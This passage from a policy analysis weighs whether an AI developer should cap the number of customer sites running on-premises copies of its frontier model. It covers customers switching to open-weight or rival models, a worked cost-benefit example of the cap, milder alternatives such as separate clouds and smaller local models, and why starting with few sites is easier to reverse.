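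Some customers would choose open-weight models whatever Anthropic did. Cornelißen argues that on-site Claude would not suit an organization that wants to keep operating if its supplier withdraws or an export ban cuts it off, and recommends open-weight models instead. Access to closed models can be interrupted. Amazon, for example, has had to announce that Fable 5 was "back" on Bedrock. Anthropic would lose little by refusing to install Claude for these organizations, because an installed copy would not have met their main need.

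Refused customers might also turn to a less careful closed-model developer. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, warning that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If a bank gets an equally capable model from a rival with poorer security, Anthropic's strict limit protects its own weights but not the public. This is a good reason to want the same limits for every developer, but a less persuasive reason for one company to drop its own, because only a few developers have models this capable, and a thief who could already steal one would still gain from a second, better one.

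Limiting the number of sites can also be expensive. In the worked example, a developer that did not trust its hardware would have to turn away 43 of 50 customers. If each site brought in $5 million a year in profit, the limit would cost the developer $215 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a theft by about 4 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than about $5 billion in damage. A developer that expected to lose $1 billion itself would have no financial reason to accept the limit. The limit would be justified only by the harm a theft would do to other people, so developers may set looser limits than the public would want.

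Some options would reduce these drawbacks without installing a leading model everywhere. Customers that can use a separate cloud such as GovCloud could use the strongest models there, in buildings that AWS controls. Others could run an older or smaller model on-site and send only their less sensitive work to a better one. Cornelißen also describes an option Anthropic introduced in November that lets customers run Anthropic's software for AI agents on their own network with a model they choose. Anthropic can sell that software without sending customers the weights of a closed model.

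It is also easier to loosen a limit than to tighten it. A developer that starts with seven sites can approve an eighth at any time, while one that starts with fifty would have to break contracts and remove equipment that customers' staff use every day to cut back. The developer can learn from the early sites how often servers shut down without explanation, whether licensees let inspectors in and how quickly technicians arrive, and use those results to decide how many more sites to accept. It can't measure the rate of theft this way, because the rate is too low.
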